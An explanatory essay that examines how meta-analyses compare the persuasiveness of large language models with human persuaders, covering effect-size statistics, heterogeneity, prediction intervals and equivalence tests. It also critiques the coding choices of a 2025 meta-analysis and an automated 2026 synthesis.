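# What meta-analyses of AI versus human persuasion can and cannot show

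## How persuasion experiments are scored and pooled

In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies made public up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues define persuasion as any deliberate effort to move attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction, provided that its effect on people is measured. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have run many experiments measuring the persuasiveness of large language models, the AI systems that write text and hold conversations, and have often compared them with human persuaders on the same task. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments into one average. In several meta-analyses, AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average, while in experiments from 2026, newer models were more persuasive than expert humans. Both kinds of result depend on how researchers score changes in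 attitudes, beliefs or behaviour.

### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a full version of the usual design. In three of its four studies, each participant (the persuadee) first rated a British policy proposal on three 0-to-100 items, and the mean was the attitude score. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee answered the same items again. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was a human or a machine.

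Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the persuader. If the people who met the AI finish at 62 and the people who met a human finish at 57, differences in politics or temperament are an unlikely explanation. Analysts use the first rating to compare people who started from the same point, so that the wide spread of initial opinion does not obscure the effect. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for medical reviewers, prefer this adjustment as the most precise and least biased option. The neutral chat, known as an active control, measures how much ratings would have changed without persuasion, since people may shift a little merely because they answer a question twice.

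Many experiments depart from this plan. Some replace the conversation with a single written message, and some measure attitudes only at the end. Others ask readers to rate how persuasive a message seems. Researchers call this rating perceived effectiveness, and it does not measure any change in the reader.

An experiment can test whether an AI persuades people by comparing an AI group with a control group. Without human persuaders, though, even a well-run experiment can't show whether the AI is more persuasive than a human. Linch (2026) gives a well-known example in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent through conversations with GPT-4, but they had no human persuaders to compare it with.

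The AI-human difference is the effect of the AI minus the effect of the human on the same task, so a positive value means the AI persuaded more. The control group cancels out in the subtraction, so an experiment can measure this difference without one. Without a control group, though, the experiment can't distinguish an AI and a human who each move people by ten points from a pair who move nobody, because the difference is zero in both cases.

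Results also depend heavily on the comparator, the person or material that represents the human side. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which an advocate argued in favour of immigration. The chatbots held typed conversations, with a median of seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. Any difference in persuasion could therefore come from the format as well as the persuader.

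Testing whether an AI persuades more than the best humans is harder still, because an average over ordinary crowd workers doesn't show how well the best humans persuade. Researchers have to find skilled persuaders and give them a reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited, among others, 56 elite competitive debaters, paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes. The debaters moved persuadees 8.3 percentage points (pp) further than the control chat did, and the AI moved persuadees 4.6 pp further than the debaters did.

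### From percentage points to Hedges' g

A gap in points is easy to read and awkward to combine with gaps from other studies, because researchers use different scales. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had to put together 5-point agreement scales, a 101-point scale and the share of people who complied with a persuader. The usual remedy is to divide each gap by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers in its own study, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The version that Cochrane, the network behind the medical handbook, uses in its reviews is Hedges' g:

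g = J × (mean of AI group − mean of human group) / S

S = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are the groups' SDs, S is the pooled SD, and J is a small correction for the tendency of small samples to overstate the effect.

Suppose the AI group finishes 5 percentage points ahead, with 500 people and an SD of 27 in each group. The pooled SD is then 27, and 5 divided by 27 is 0.185. The correction factor J is 0.999, so g is about 0.19. The correction matters only in very small experiments (with ten people in each group, J would be 0.96).

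The SD of 27 is an assumption, and g depends on it. The same 5 pp gap gives a g of 0.25 with an SD of 20, and 0.14 with an SD of 35. A persuader therefore looks stronger in a sample of like-minded people than in one that spans the full range of opinion, even if it moves both by the same number of points. Cochrane warns of this problem and suggests that it may sometimes be better to divide by an SD from a large outside sample.

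Analysts also have to choose which SD to divide by. They can use the SD of people's final attitudes or the SD of the changes between the first and second ratings, which can be very different. If final attitudes have an SD of 27 and the two ratings correlate at 0.85, the changes have an SD of only about 15, and the same 5 pp gap gives a standardised effect of 0.34 instead of 0.19. Deeks and colleagues advise against mixing the two kinds of standardised effect in one average, although they also cite a check on 21 osteoarthritis meta-analyses in which mixing made no detectable difference. Mixing probably matters more in persuasion experiments, because two ratings taken fifteen minutes apart tend to be highly correlated.

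Yes-or-no outcomes require another conversion. One common method, which Deeks and colleagues describe, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or 0.551. If 60 percent of people comply with an AI and 55 percent comply with a human, the odds ratio is 1.23 and the standardised difference is about 0.11. A lead of 5 percentage points in compliance can therefore enter a meta-analysis as quite a different number from the same lead in attitude.

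### The average and the spread around it

Once every study has an effect size, the meta-analyst must decide how much weight to give each one, because some estimates are more reliable than others. A study's standard error (SE) measures how much its estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study with new participants. The pooled effect is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying each estimate by its weight, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the weights. The simplest weight is 1/SE², which gives large, precise studies the most influence.

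That rule suits a literature in which every study estimates the same true effect. Persuasion is not such a literature. Hölbling and colleagues' pool includes vaccination messages that GPT-3 wrote and live quiz conversations with Claude, and there is no reason why the true AI-human difference should be identical in both. A random-effects model accepts this. It treats the true effects as scattered around a mean, usually in a bell curve, and estimates the variance of that scatter, tau squared (τ²). The weight, as training slides from Cochrane (2022) give it, becomes

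weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

The extra term makes the weights more equal. By precision alone, a large study with a standard error of 0.03 counts eleven times as much as a small one with a standard error of 0.10. If the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.10, it counts less than twice as much. The reasoning is that when effects differ from place to place, a small study in a new setting still adds information about the mean. But as Deeks and colleagues point out, this also gives more weight to any bias among small studies, which can arise if researchers tend to publish small experiments only when the result is striking.

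Variation between studies in their true effects goes by the name of heterogeneity. Tau squared measures its size. A second statistic, I², measures its share of the total variation:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical SE²) × 100%

Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76 percent, which means that roughly three quarters of the variation among their estimates reflects differences between studies and the rest is chance. I² depends on the precision of the studies as well as the scatter of the true effects, so a high value does not necessarily mean a wide scatter, though readers often take it that way. With τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, at 0.10 and a typical standard error of 0.10, I² is 50 percent. If larger samples reduce the typical standard error to 0.03, I² rises to 92 percent, though the true effects are no more scattered. Estimates of both τ and I² are also imprecise when there are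 few studies.

The same distinction separates two intervals. The confidence interval of a pooled effect describes uncertainty about the mean of the true effects. Deeks and colleagues stress that it does not describe how much the effects vary. The prediction interval does, and it covers the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the pooled effect, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier from a statistical table that grows as the number of studies shrinks. Suppose twelve experiments have a pooled AI-human difference of zero, a standard error of 0.04 and a τ of 0.10. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.08. On the attitude scale above, with its SD of 27, that is about 2 pp either way, which looks precise. But the prediction interval runs from −0.24 to 0.24, or more than 6 pp either way. The next experiment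 could show a true lead for the AI larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found over elite debaters, or an equally large lead for the humans, and neither could be predicted from the pooled average alone.

Adding more studies would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would keep most of its width. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) argue that every meta-analysis should report a prediction interval because τ² and I² are hard to interpret. However, the interval relies on the assumption that effects are normally distributed, and Deeks and colleagues caution that it can be spuriously wide or narrow when there are very few studies.

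### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the true difference were zero. A non-significant comparison of AI and human persuaders does not show that the two are equally persuasive, because there may be too little data to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant test.

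No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is smaller than some amount they care about. In the method Lakens explains, they choose that amount first. If they consider any difference under a g of 0.1 too small to matter (2.7 pp on the scale with an SD of 27), the equivalence bounds are −0.1 and 0.1. They then use one one-sided test to try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below −0.1, and another to try to reject the hypothesis that it is at or above 0.1. If they can reject both, they may call the two sides equivalent within those bounds. In a meta-analysis, they can instead check whether the 90 percent confidence interval of the pooled effect falls entirely between the bounds.

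In the imaginary pool of twelve experiments, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.07. The average difference is therefore equivalent to zero if the smallest gap that matters is 0.1, but the result is inconclusive if it is 0.05. Lakens describes two other possible outcomes. A difference can be statistically significant and too large or too uncertain to count as equivalent, or it can be significant but trivial, which happens in very large samples.

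Narrower equivalence bounds require larger samples. Lakens calculates that a single experiment needs 1,713 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence within 0.1 when the true difference is zero, and 429 in each group for equivalence within 0.2. An experiment with 100 people in each group can hardly establish that an AI and a human are equally persuasive, whatever its p-value.

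### What "superhuman" can mean

"Superhuman" has at least four meanings in discussions of AI persuasion, and an AI may meet one without coming close to the next. The weakest is "better than the average person." Noels and colleagues sort the studies in their survey into superhuman, on par, inferior and no comparison, but a "superhuman" label shows only that the AI outperformed the people a study recruited. A more demanding meaning is "better than trained professionals at their own task," such as salespeople at selling or canvassers at raising money. Linch ranks the median professional one tier above the median human and peak human ability above both, with examples like Henry Kissinger at diplomacy.

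The claim that an AI is more persuasive than every human tested is stricter still, and it is hard to check because each person holds only a limited number of conversations. The 56 debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study shared 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If changes in attitude have an SD of 15 percentage points, the standard error of a single debater's average is about 3.5 points, so some debaters will look unusually persuasive by luck. The researchers dealt with this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average of that person's group, and none of the 318 individual estimates then exceeded the AI's. This is strong evidence about the people they recruited, but it doesn't show that the AI would outperform exceptional persuaders who weren't in the sample.

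In its strongest sense, superhuman persuasion is the power to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest, which requires no comparison with human persuaders. This definition comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first published scheme for tracking catastrophic risks, which graded persuasion in four levels. "Medium" meant content about as effective as an ordinary op-ed or a conversation with a typical individual, and "High" meant the influence of a "country-wide change agent". "Critical" meant the power defined above, which OpenAI called a superhuman persuasive threat. The company dropped persuasion from the framework's list of dangers in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the definition is still useful for marking the far end of the scale.

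An AI-human difference, however large, does not show whether an AI has that last kind of power, because it measures the AI's lead over other persuaders rather than how many people give way. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various classes of human. Despite that lead, more than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the policy, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

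## The meta-analyses and what each found

Three meta-analyses compare AI with human persuaders across a range of topics. The two older ones, from 2023 and 2025, found no significant average difference, while the newest, from July 2026, found a small advantage for AI. Much of the disagreement comes from decisions about what counts as AI, what counts as a human comparator and what counts as a separate result.

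### Machines as communicators

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, far more than either later team. They asked whether people respond differently to an AI, such as a virtual assistant, robot journalist or AI doctor, than to a human in the same role. The outcomes were perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Across all four combined, they concluded that AI was as persuasive as humans. AI was less effective at changing intentions but did not differ significantly on the other three outcomes.

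The deficit in intentions but not in behaviour is odd, because people usually form an intention before they act. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) report that, in the meta-analysis, AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as an AI newscast, but not in two-way communication, such as a live chat. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, however, AI beat expert humans in typed conversation, so the older pattern may reflect the chatbots of its time. The meta-analysis appeared in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT, so few of its experiments can have involved a modern language model.

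Another difficulty is that experiments on "AI versus human" sources vary different things. Chang and colleagues distinguish three designs. In the first, people read messages written by an AI or a human without being told which. In the second, the messages carry truthful labels. In the third, everyone reads the same set of messages, but researchers tell some readers that an AI wrote them and others that a human did.

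Chang and colleagues' own experiment is of the last kind. They recruited 480 American smokers and had ChatGPT write every message about quitting. They told some smokers that AI had created the campaign and others that a group of experts and creative writers had. Smokers found the experts more credible, but the label made no difference to their intention to quit or to any other outcome. An experiment like this can show whether people are prejudiced against machines, but not whether an AI writes more persuasively than a person, because ChatGPT wrote all the messages.

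Huang and Wang say they compare AI and human "agency", a term broad enough to cover both experiments that change only whether a message is labeled as coming from an AI or a human and experiments that compare messages written by each. To the extent that the 121 experiments varied only the label, their average measures how people feel about a machine as a source. The average is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive any particular AI is, and even weaker evidence about current models.

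### Language models against human persuaders

Hölbling and colleagues asked the narrower question of how well large language models persuade people compared with human persuaders. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 for English-language papers published after December 2022. A paper's title had to contain a form of the word "persuade" along with a term such as "AI", "GPT" or "large language model". The search returned 199 records, or 112 without duplicates. The first author discarded 63 of these based on title and abstract, leaving 49 to read in full.

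To qualify, a paper had to compare AI and human content directly, using a separate group for each, measure some form of persuasive effectiveness, and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The team rejected 38 papers for their methods and another four because they lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not supply enough of them when asked. Seven papers remained. The team took one effect from each experiment, choosing the measure closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. It used perceived effectiveness only when a paper had no better measure.

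The rule about titles excludes more relevant studies than it might seem to. Sehgal and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with ordinary health messages in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*. The title contains no form of "persuade", so the search would have missed the paper regardless of its publication date. Such a search will often miss studies that describe attitude change in other terms, such as belief revision or vaccine intentions.

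Three of the seven papers involve live conversation with an AI. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had an AI or a paid human try to steer people's answers in a quiz. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) used one-on-one debates. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for assessing the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, and compared chatbots with campaign advertisements.

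The other four papers used single written messages. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) compared vaccination messages by GPT-3 with real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Goldstein and colleagues (2024) studied propaganda, and Chu and Liu (2024) studied stories about health. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared policy arguments by AI with policy arguments by lay people.

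| Paper | AI model | Format | Topic | Outcome | Human comparator | Effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | Compliance | Paid persuaders | 1 | 708 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | Attitude change | Campaign advertisements | 2 | 8,411 |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | Attitude change | Debate opponents | 2 | 600 |
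| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Message | Health | Policy support; intention | Human-written messages | 2 | 734 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Message | Propaganda | Agreement | Human-written propaganda | 1 | 4,116 |
| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | Message | Vaccination | Perceived effectiveness | CDC messages | 2 | 1,245 |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Message | Politics | Policy support | Messages by lay people | 2 | 1,608 |

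The pool contains 12 effects and 17,422 participants, nearly half of them from Chen and colleagues' two experiments. The pooled AI-human difference is g = 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and an I² of 76 percent. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, the AI would lead by about half a point on average, with an interval from 1.3 points in favour of the humans to 2.5 points in favour of the AI.

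The human side of this average combines sources as different as a stranger arguing in a debate, a lay writer, a public health agency and a political advertisement. Nothing in the pool resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' elite debaters. Five of the 12 effects come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The average effect has changed little across revisions. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included one more paper, had 20,184 participants in total, and found an average of g = 0.01. In the final version, the team also checked whether unreviewed papers had distorted the result. With only peer-reviewed papers, the average was 0.05, still not significantly different from zero. However, this check removed three effects, apparently the three that involve Claude, since the papers by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues were preprints.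 The peer-reviewed average therefore covers only older models.

### Why an automated synthesis favoured the AI

Two of the three researchers behind that meta-analysis, Maier and Feuerriegel, later helped build a system that automates meta-analysis. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave the system a similar question and used the earlier meta-analysis as their main benchmark. Separate AI agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, planned the review, searched for papers, screened them for eligibility, extracted the statistics and checked them against the text. Ordinary statistical code then calculated the average. The run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50.

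The system retrieved 28 records, judged 19 papers eligible and found usable numbers in eight. It took 20 effects from these eight papers, averaging g = 0.143, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I² of 88 percent. The AI's advantage is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The table shows how many effects each synthesis drew from each paper.

| Paper | Hölbling and colleagues | Taherinezhad and colleagues |
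|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1 | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 0 |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| Chu and Liu | 2 | 0 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Karinshak and colleagues | 2 | 6 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | 6 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| Lim and Schmälzle | 0 | 1 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the retrieval of papers. Retrieval certainly contributed, because the system missed one of the original seven papers in its search and could not obtain the full text of another. Judging by the list of included papers, these were the papers by Chen and colleagues and by Chu and Liu, which together supplied more than half of the participants in the earlier pool.

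But the two syntheses also report different values for papers they share. The team could match seven effects across them, and the matched values had a correlation of 0.69, which is not statistically significant with so few pairs (p = 0.085). If the syntheses' results differed only because they retrieved different papers, the matched values would have been nearly identical.

The meta-analyses disagree partly because papers contribute different numbers of effects. Under random-effects weighting, a paper that contributes six effects has far more influence here than a paper that contributes one. For each of Karinshak and colleagues' two experiments, the system recorded three outcomes from the same readers: perceived effectiveness, argument strength and attitude towards vaccination. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe a standard random-effects model, which treats such outcomes as independent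 and so makes the average look more precise than it is.

The system also appears to have counted Bai and colleagues' work twice. It lists three experiments under the title of the published article and three more under *AI-Generated Messages Can Be Used to Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*. Both sets cover a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a group of several policies, and both used GPT-3 once and GPT-3.5 twice. The second paper is almost certainly an earlier version of the published article. If so, the 20 effects come from only 11 distinct experiments. When Taherinezhad and colleagues scored the system's accuracy, they counted seven of the eight papers as relevant, including the apparent duplicate.

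The wording of the question probably mattered more. Hölbling and colleagues required a comparison with a human persuader or a human-written text. The system's instructions specified AI messages "compared with non-LLM or human-authored control messages", so a neutral text on an unrelated subject would qualify as a control.

The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that the system did make comparisons of this kind. All four GPT-3.5 effects come from Bai and colleagues' experiments. They average 0.17, with an interval that excludes zero. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that the AI's messages were overall about as effective as lay people's and clearly more effective only than a neutral message, so the average AI-human difference from these experiments should be close to zero. A value of 0.17 looks much more like the effect of the AI's messages compared with the neutral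 text.

The two syntheses coded the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues very differently. Hölbling and colleagues took one effect from it, comparing how often people complied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with a human persuader. The automated system took four effects, one for compliance and one for accuracy (the percentage of questions that people answered correctly) for each of two models, Claude and DeepSeek v3. Accuracy is a poor measure of persuasion here because the persuaders sometimes argued for wrong answers, so successful persuasion could either raise or lower it.

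In the automated synthesis, the two Claude effects average 0.39 and the two DeepSeek effects average 0.28, the highest values reported for any model. In the earlier synthesis, the same paper seems to have counted slightly in favour of the humans. The regression in that synthesis on model, format and topic implies a value of about −0.07 for an experiment with this design, though the coded value may differ from this fitted one. But removing the three preprint effects, including this one, raised the overall average, which would be surprising if the quiz had been coded as a large effect in favour of the AI.

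A negative value is hard to reconcile with a paper whose title says that language models are *more* persuasive than incentivised humans. If Hölbling and colleagues had used 0.39 instead for this one effect, which has roughly a twelfth of the weight, their average would have risen from 0.02 to about 0.06. The result would still not have been significant, but that is a large change from one coding decision.

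The system also wrongly included one paper, which by elimination was *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2024), a study of how people judge messages when they know the source. The earlier meta-analysis's lead author judged it irrelevant because it concerned preferences for AI messages rather than persuasion. Taherinezhad and colleagues accept that including it was an error, but it had little effect on the average. When they removed the effects one at a time, the average stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16, so no single effect accounts for the gap.

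### Old models in a new search

The system searched in July 2026, but its pool is hardly newer than the earlier meta-analysis's. Thirteen of the 20 effects are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and one is for Bloom, an open model from the same period. The other six are for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. No paper in the pool is dated after 2025. The team capped the number of records the system could take from each database, which limits the cost of a run but makes it easy to miss recent work.

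The meta-analysis by Taherinezhad and colleagues cannot separate the effect of a newer model from differences in task, outcome and comparator, because each model was tested in different experiments. Every GPT-3.5 effect is from Bai and colleagues' written messages, and every Claude and DeepSeek effect is from Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz conversations. Taherinezhad and colleagues say that their cumulative average, which adds studies in order of date, gives insight into how persuasiveness increased as models improved. The averages by model seem consistent with this, at 0.07 for GPT-3, 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may well be more persuasive, but experiments that test old and new models on the same task would give better evidence.

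### Whether 0.02 and 0.14 agree

Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two averages as broadly similar. They write that the estimates "overlapped to a large extent" and that the difference of 0.123 is within a tolerance of 0.20, which they borrow from research on whether reanalyses of the same study reach the same conclusion.

The two confidence intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, about a quarter of the narrower interval, and neither contains the other meta-analysis's average. If the estimates came from independent data, the gap between them would be about 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. But the meta-analyses share five papers, which should have brought their estimates closer together.

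A tolerance of 0.20 may be reasonable for a first test of whether an automated system works at all, but it is too wide for deciding who persuades better. Under this standard, an average of 0.02 "agrees" with anything from −0.18 to 0.22, a range that includes clear wins for either side. On the scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, 0.20 is 5.4 percentage points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points, or about 0.17, so a test with this tolerance could not distinguish that lead from a tie.

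The 2025 meta-analysis suggests that researchers have not found a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, while the 2026 one suggests that AI is more persuasive. The 2025 average is the better estimate of the difference because that meta-analysis included only comparisons with humans and took one effect per experiment. Even that number is provisional, since the meta-analysis may have miscoded the quiz. The 2026 average is too distorted by repeated results, and probably by neutral comparators, to count as evidence that AI has become more persuasive than humans.

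### Neighbouring questions

Other meta-analyses from 2026 appear from their titles to compare AI with human persuaders, but they address different questions. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (2026) covers computer-generated characters who promote products on social media. It examines whether looking human makes an influencer more persuasive and finds, among other things, that anime-like characters do worse against plain backgrounds or without a visible follower count. A marketing team could write every word for both kinds of influencer, in which case the comparison would involve no AI persuader.

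The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies threats to public information, pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*, participants in more recent studies rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible, while scepticism towards deepfakes and other visual misinformation grew. The panel also examined how far warnings and labels reduce belief. These findings concern whether people can recognise false content and what helps them do so. A rise in the credibility of AI-generated text over time doesn't show that it is more persuasive than text a human would have written.

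## What a pooled average near zero can and cannot establish

The 2025 average of g = 0.02 is a fairly precise estimate of the mean AI-human difference across experiments like the 12 in the pool. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.048 to 0.093, so a mean lead much above 0.1 for either side is hard to reconcile with the data. The equivalence test that Lakens describes uses the 90 percent interval, which runs from about −0.04 to 0.08. The two sides are therefore equivalent on average within bounds of 0.1, but the test does not show equivalence within 0.05.

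Hölbling and colleagues word their main conclusion carefully, as "insufficient evidence" for an overall difference. But they also write that they calculated the confidence interval to quantify "the expected range of true effects", which requires a prediction interval. With an I² of 76 percent, the true effects must spread well beyond the confidence interval.

### The range for the next study

The published figures are enough for an approximate prediction interval. The confidence interval is 0.141 wide, and dividing this by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.036 for the mean. (An appendix puts the upper end at 0.099 instead of 0.093, but only 0.093 fits the reported p-value.) If all 12 experiments were equally precise, the total variance of a single estimate would be 12 times the square of that standard error:

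SE² + τ² = 12 × 0.036² ≈ 0.0155

Multiplying this total by the I² of 76 percent gives

τ² = 0.76 × 0.0155 ≈ 0.0118, and τ ≈ 0.11

The t multiplier for 12 effects is 2.23, which gives a prediction interval of

0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.0118 + 0.0013), or about −0.23 to 0.28

The experiments were not equally precise, since they ranged from 300 to 4,511 participants. If we instead estimate each experiment's standard error from its number of participants, assuming that half met the AI and half met the human, τ is 0.10 and the interval is −0.21 to 0.26, so treating the experiments as equally precise makes little difference.

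On the attitude scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, the wider interval runs from a human lead of about 6 percentage points to an AI lead of about 7.5. If the true effects follow a bell curve with this mean and spread, the AI is ahead in slightly under three fifths of settings and the human in the rest. Roughly one new study in ten would have a true AI lead at least as large as the 0.17 that Hackenburg and colleagues found over elite debaters, so their result is compatible with the 2025 average even before allowing for their newer model. The interval also covers only new studies that resemble the old ones. Testing a frontier model against expert persuaders is a different kind of study, so a much larger AI lead there would not contradict the average.

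An average near zero could mean that AI and humans are about equally persuasive in every experiment, or that AI is more persuasive in some and humans in others, so the differences cancel out. The spread of results points to the second explanation. The average therefore depends on which experiments researchers ran. Seven of the 12 used single messages and five used conversations, but there is no reason to think this mix represents persuasion in general. A different mix could produce a different average even if neither AI nor humans became more persuasive.

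### A regression with nearly one coefficient per paper

If the true effects vary, the natural next step is to find out what they vary with. Hölbling and colleagues tested three characteristics (the AI model, the format and the topic), and none was significant on its own. They then put all three into one regression, which gives this equation:

g = 0.442 − 0.494 × message − 0.221 × politics − 0.271 × other topic + 0.219 × GPT-3 − 0.236 × Claude

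Each variable is 1 if it applies to an experiment and 0 if it doesn't. "GPT-3" includes GPT-3.5, and "other topic" covers the quiz and the propaganda study. The baseline, with every variable at 0, is a live conversation with GPT-4 about health. Every coefficient is statistically significant, and together the variables explain 82 percent of the estimated variance of the true effects (R²).

The regression estimates six coefficients from only 12 effects, which weakens its otherwise plausible explanation of the spread. The arrangement of the papers makes this problem worse. The table shows the AI-human difference that the equation gives for each paper.

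| Format | Health | Politics | Other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No study | Salvi and colleagues (GPT-4): 0.22; Chen and colleagues (Claude): −0.02 | Schoenegger and colleagues (Claude): −0.07 |
| Single message | Karinshak and colleagues (GPT-3): 0.17; Chu and Liu (GPT-4): −0.05 | Bai and colleagues (GPT-3 and GPT-3.5): −0.05 | Goldstein and colleagues (GPT-3): −0.10 |

No two papers share the same combination of model, format and topic. The regression therefore uses six coefficients to reproduce the averages of seven papers, and almost any set of variables that separated the papers this finely would have fit about as well. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, the earlier version with eight papers, reported an R² of 84 percent.

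The coefficients also can't be separated from the peculiarities of individual papers. The regression's 0.219 advantage for GPT-3 over GPT-4 is the gap between two papers on health messages, the only topic on which both models worked in the same format. The effect was 0.167 for Karinshak and colleagues and −0.052 for Chu and Liu. Karinshak and colleagues compared GPT-3 with CDC messages and asked readers how effective the messages seemed. Chu and Liu compared GPT-4 with human-written stories and measured policy support and intentions. The different comparison texts or the different measures could produce the gap even if GPT-3 is not the better persuader. When the researchers tested the AI model on its own, the coefficient for GPT-3 changed sign, to −0.06.

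Claude's deficit of 0.236 has a similar origin. Chen and colleagues compared political conversations with Claude to campaign advertisements, while Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debate opponents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been the weaker persuader, or professionally made advertisements may have been harder to beat than strangers in an online debate.

The largest coefficient, 0.494 for format, is the sum of two differences. The first comes from GPT-4, the only model tested in both formats, since all the Claude experiments were conversations and all the GPT-3 experiments were single messages. GPT-4's conversations did better than its messages by 0.273 (0.221 against −0.052), but the conversations were about politics and the messages were about health. The regression corrects for topic with the second difference, which comes from the GPT-3 messages. They did 0.221 worse on politics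 than on health. This correction is right only if GPT-4's conversations would also have done 0.221 better on health, which nobody tested. When format was the only predictor, its coefficient was −0.048, about a tenth as large.

The same step produces the baseline of 0.442 for a live conversation with GPT-4 about health, although no paper in the pool includes one. The equation's predicted AI lead equals about 12 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 27 points. The confidence interval for g runs from 0.217 to 0.667, and the p-value is below 0.001. Sehgal and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment, with a GPT-4o chatbot that talked to people about vaccination. According to their paper's title, it did not outperform standard public health messaging.

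Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge most of the statistical problem. They urge "considerable caution" because they estimate many coefficients from few studies, and they say that the drop in unexplained variation may reflect overfitting to chance patterns in a small dataset. Yet they still describe model, format and topic as important factors in their abstract, and they suggest to practitioners that conversation may have advantages over single messages. That suggestion may well be right, but testing it requires experiments that vary the format while holding the model and topic fixed.

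The same confounding affects the apparent trend over time. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies in date order, the average moved from a slight human advantage in the earliest studies to roughly zero. AI may have improved, but later experiments also used more conversation, and Hölbling and colleagues caution against reading the trend as progress in the models.

### Twelve effects from seven papers

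To keep the 12 effects independent, Hölbling and colleagues took only one from each experiment, which avoids counting participants more than once. But five of the seven papers contribute two effects each, and experiments in the same paper usually share a research team, a procedure, a way of prompting the AI and a type of human comparator. If one of these choices favours the AI, it will do so in both experiments.

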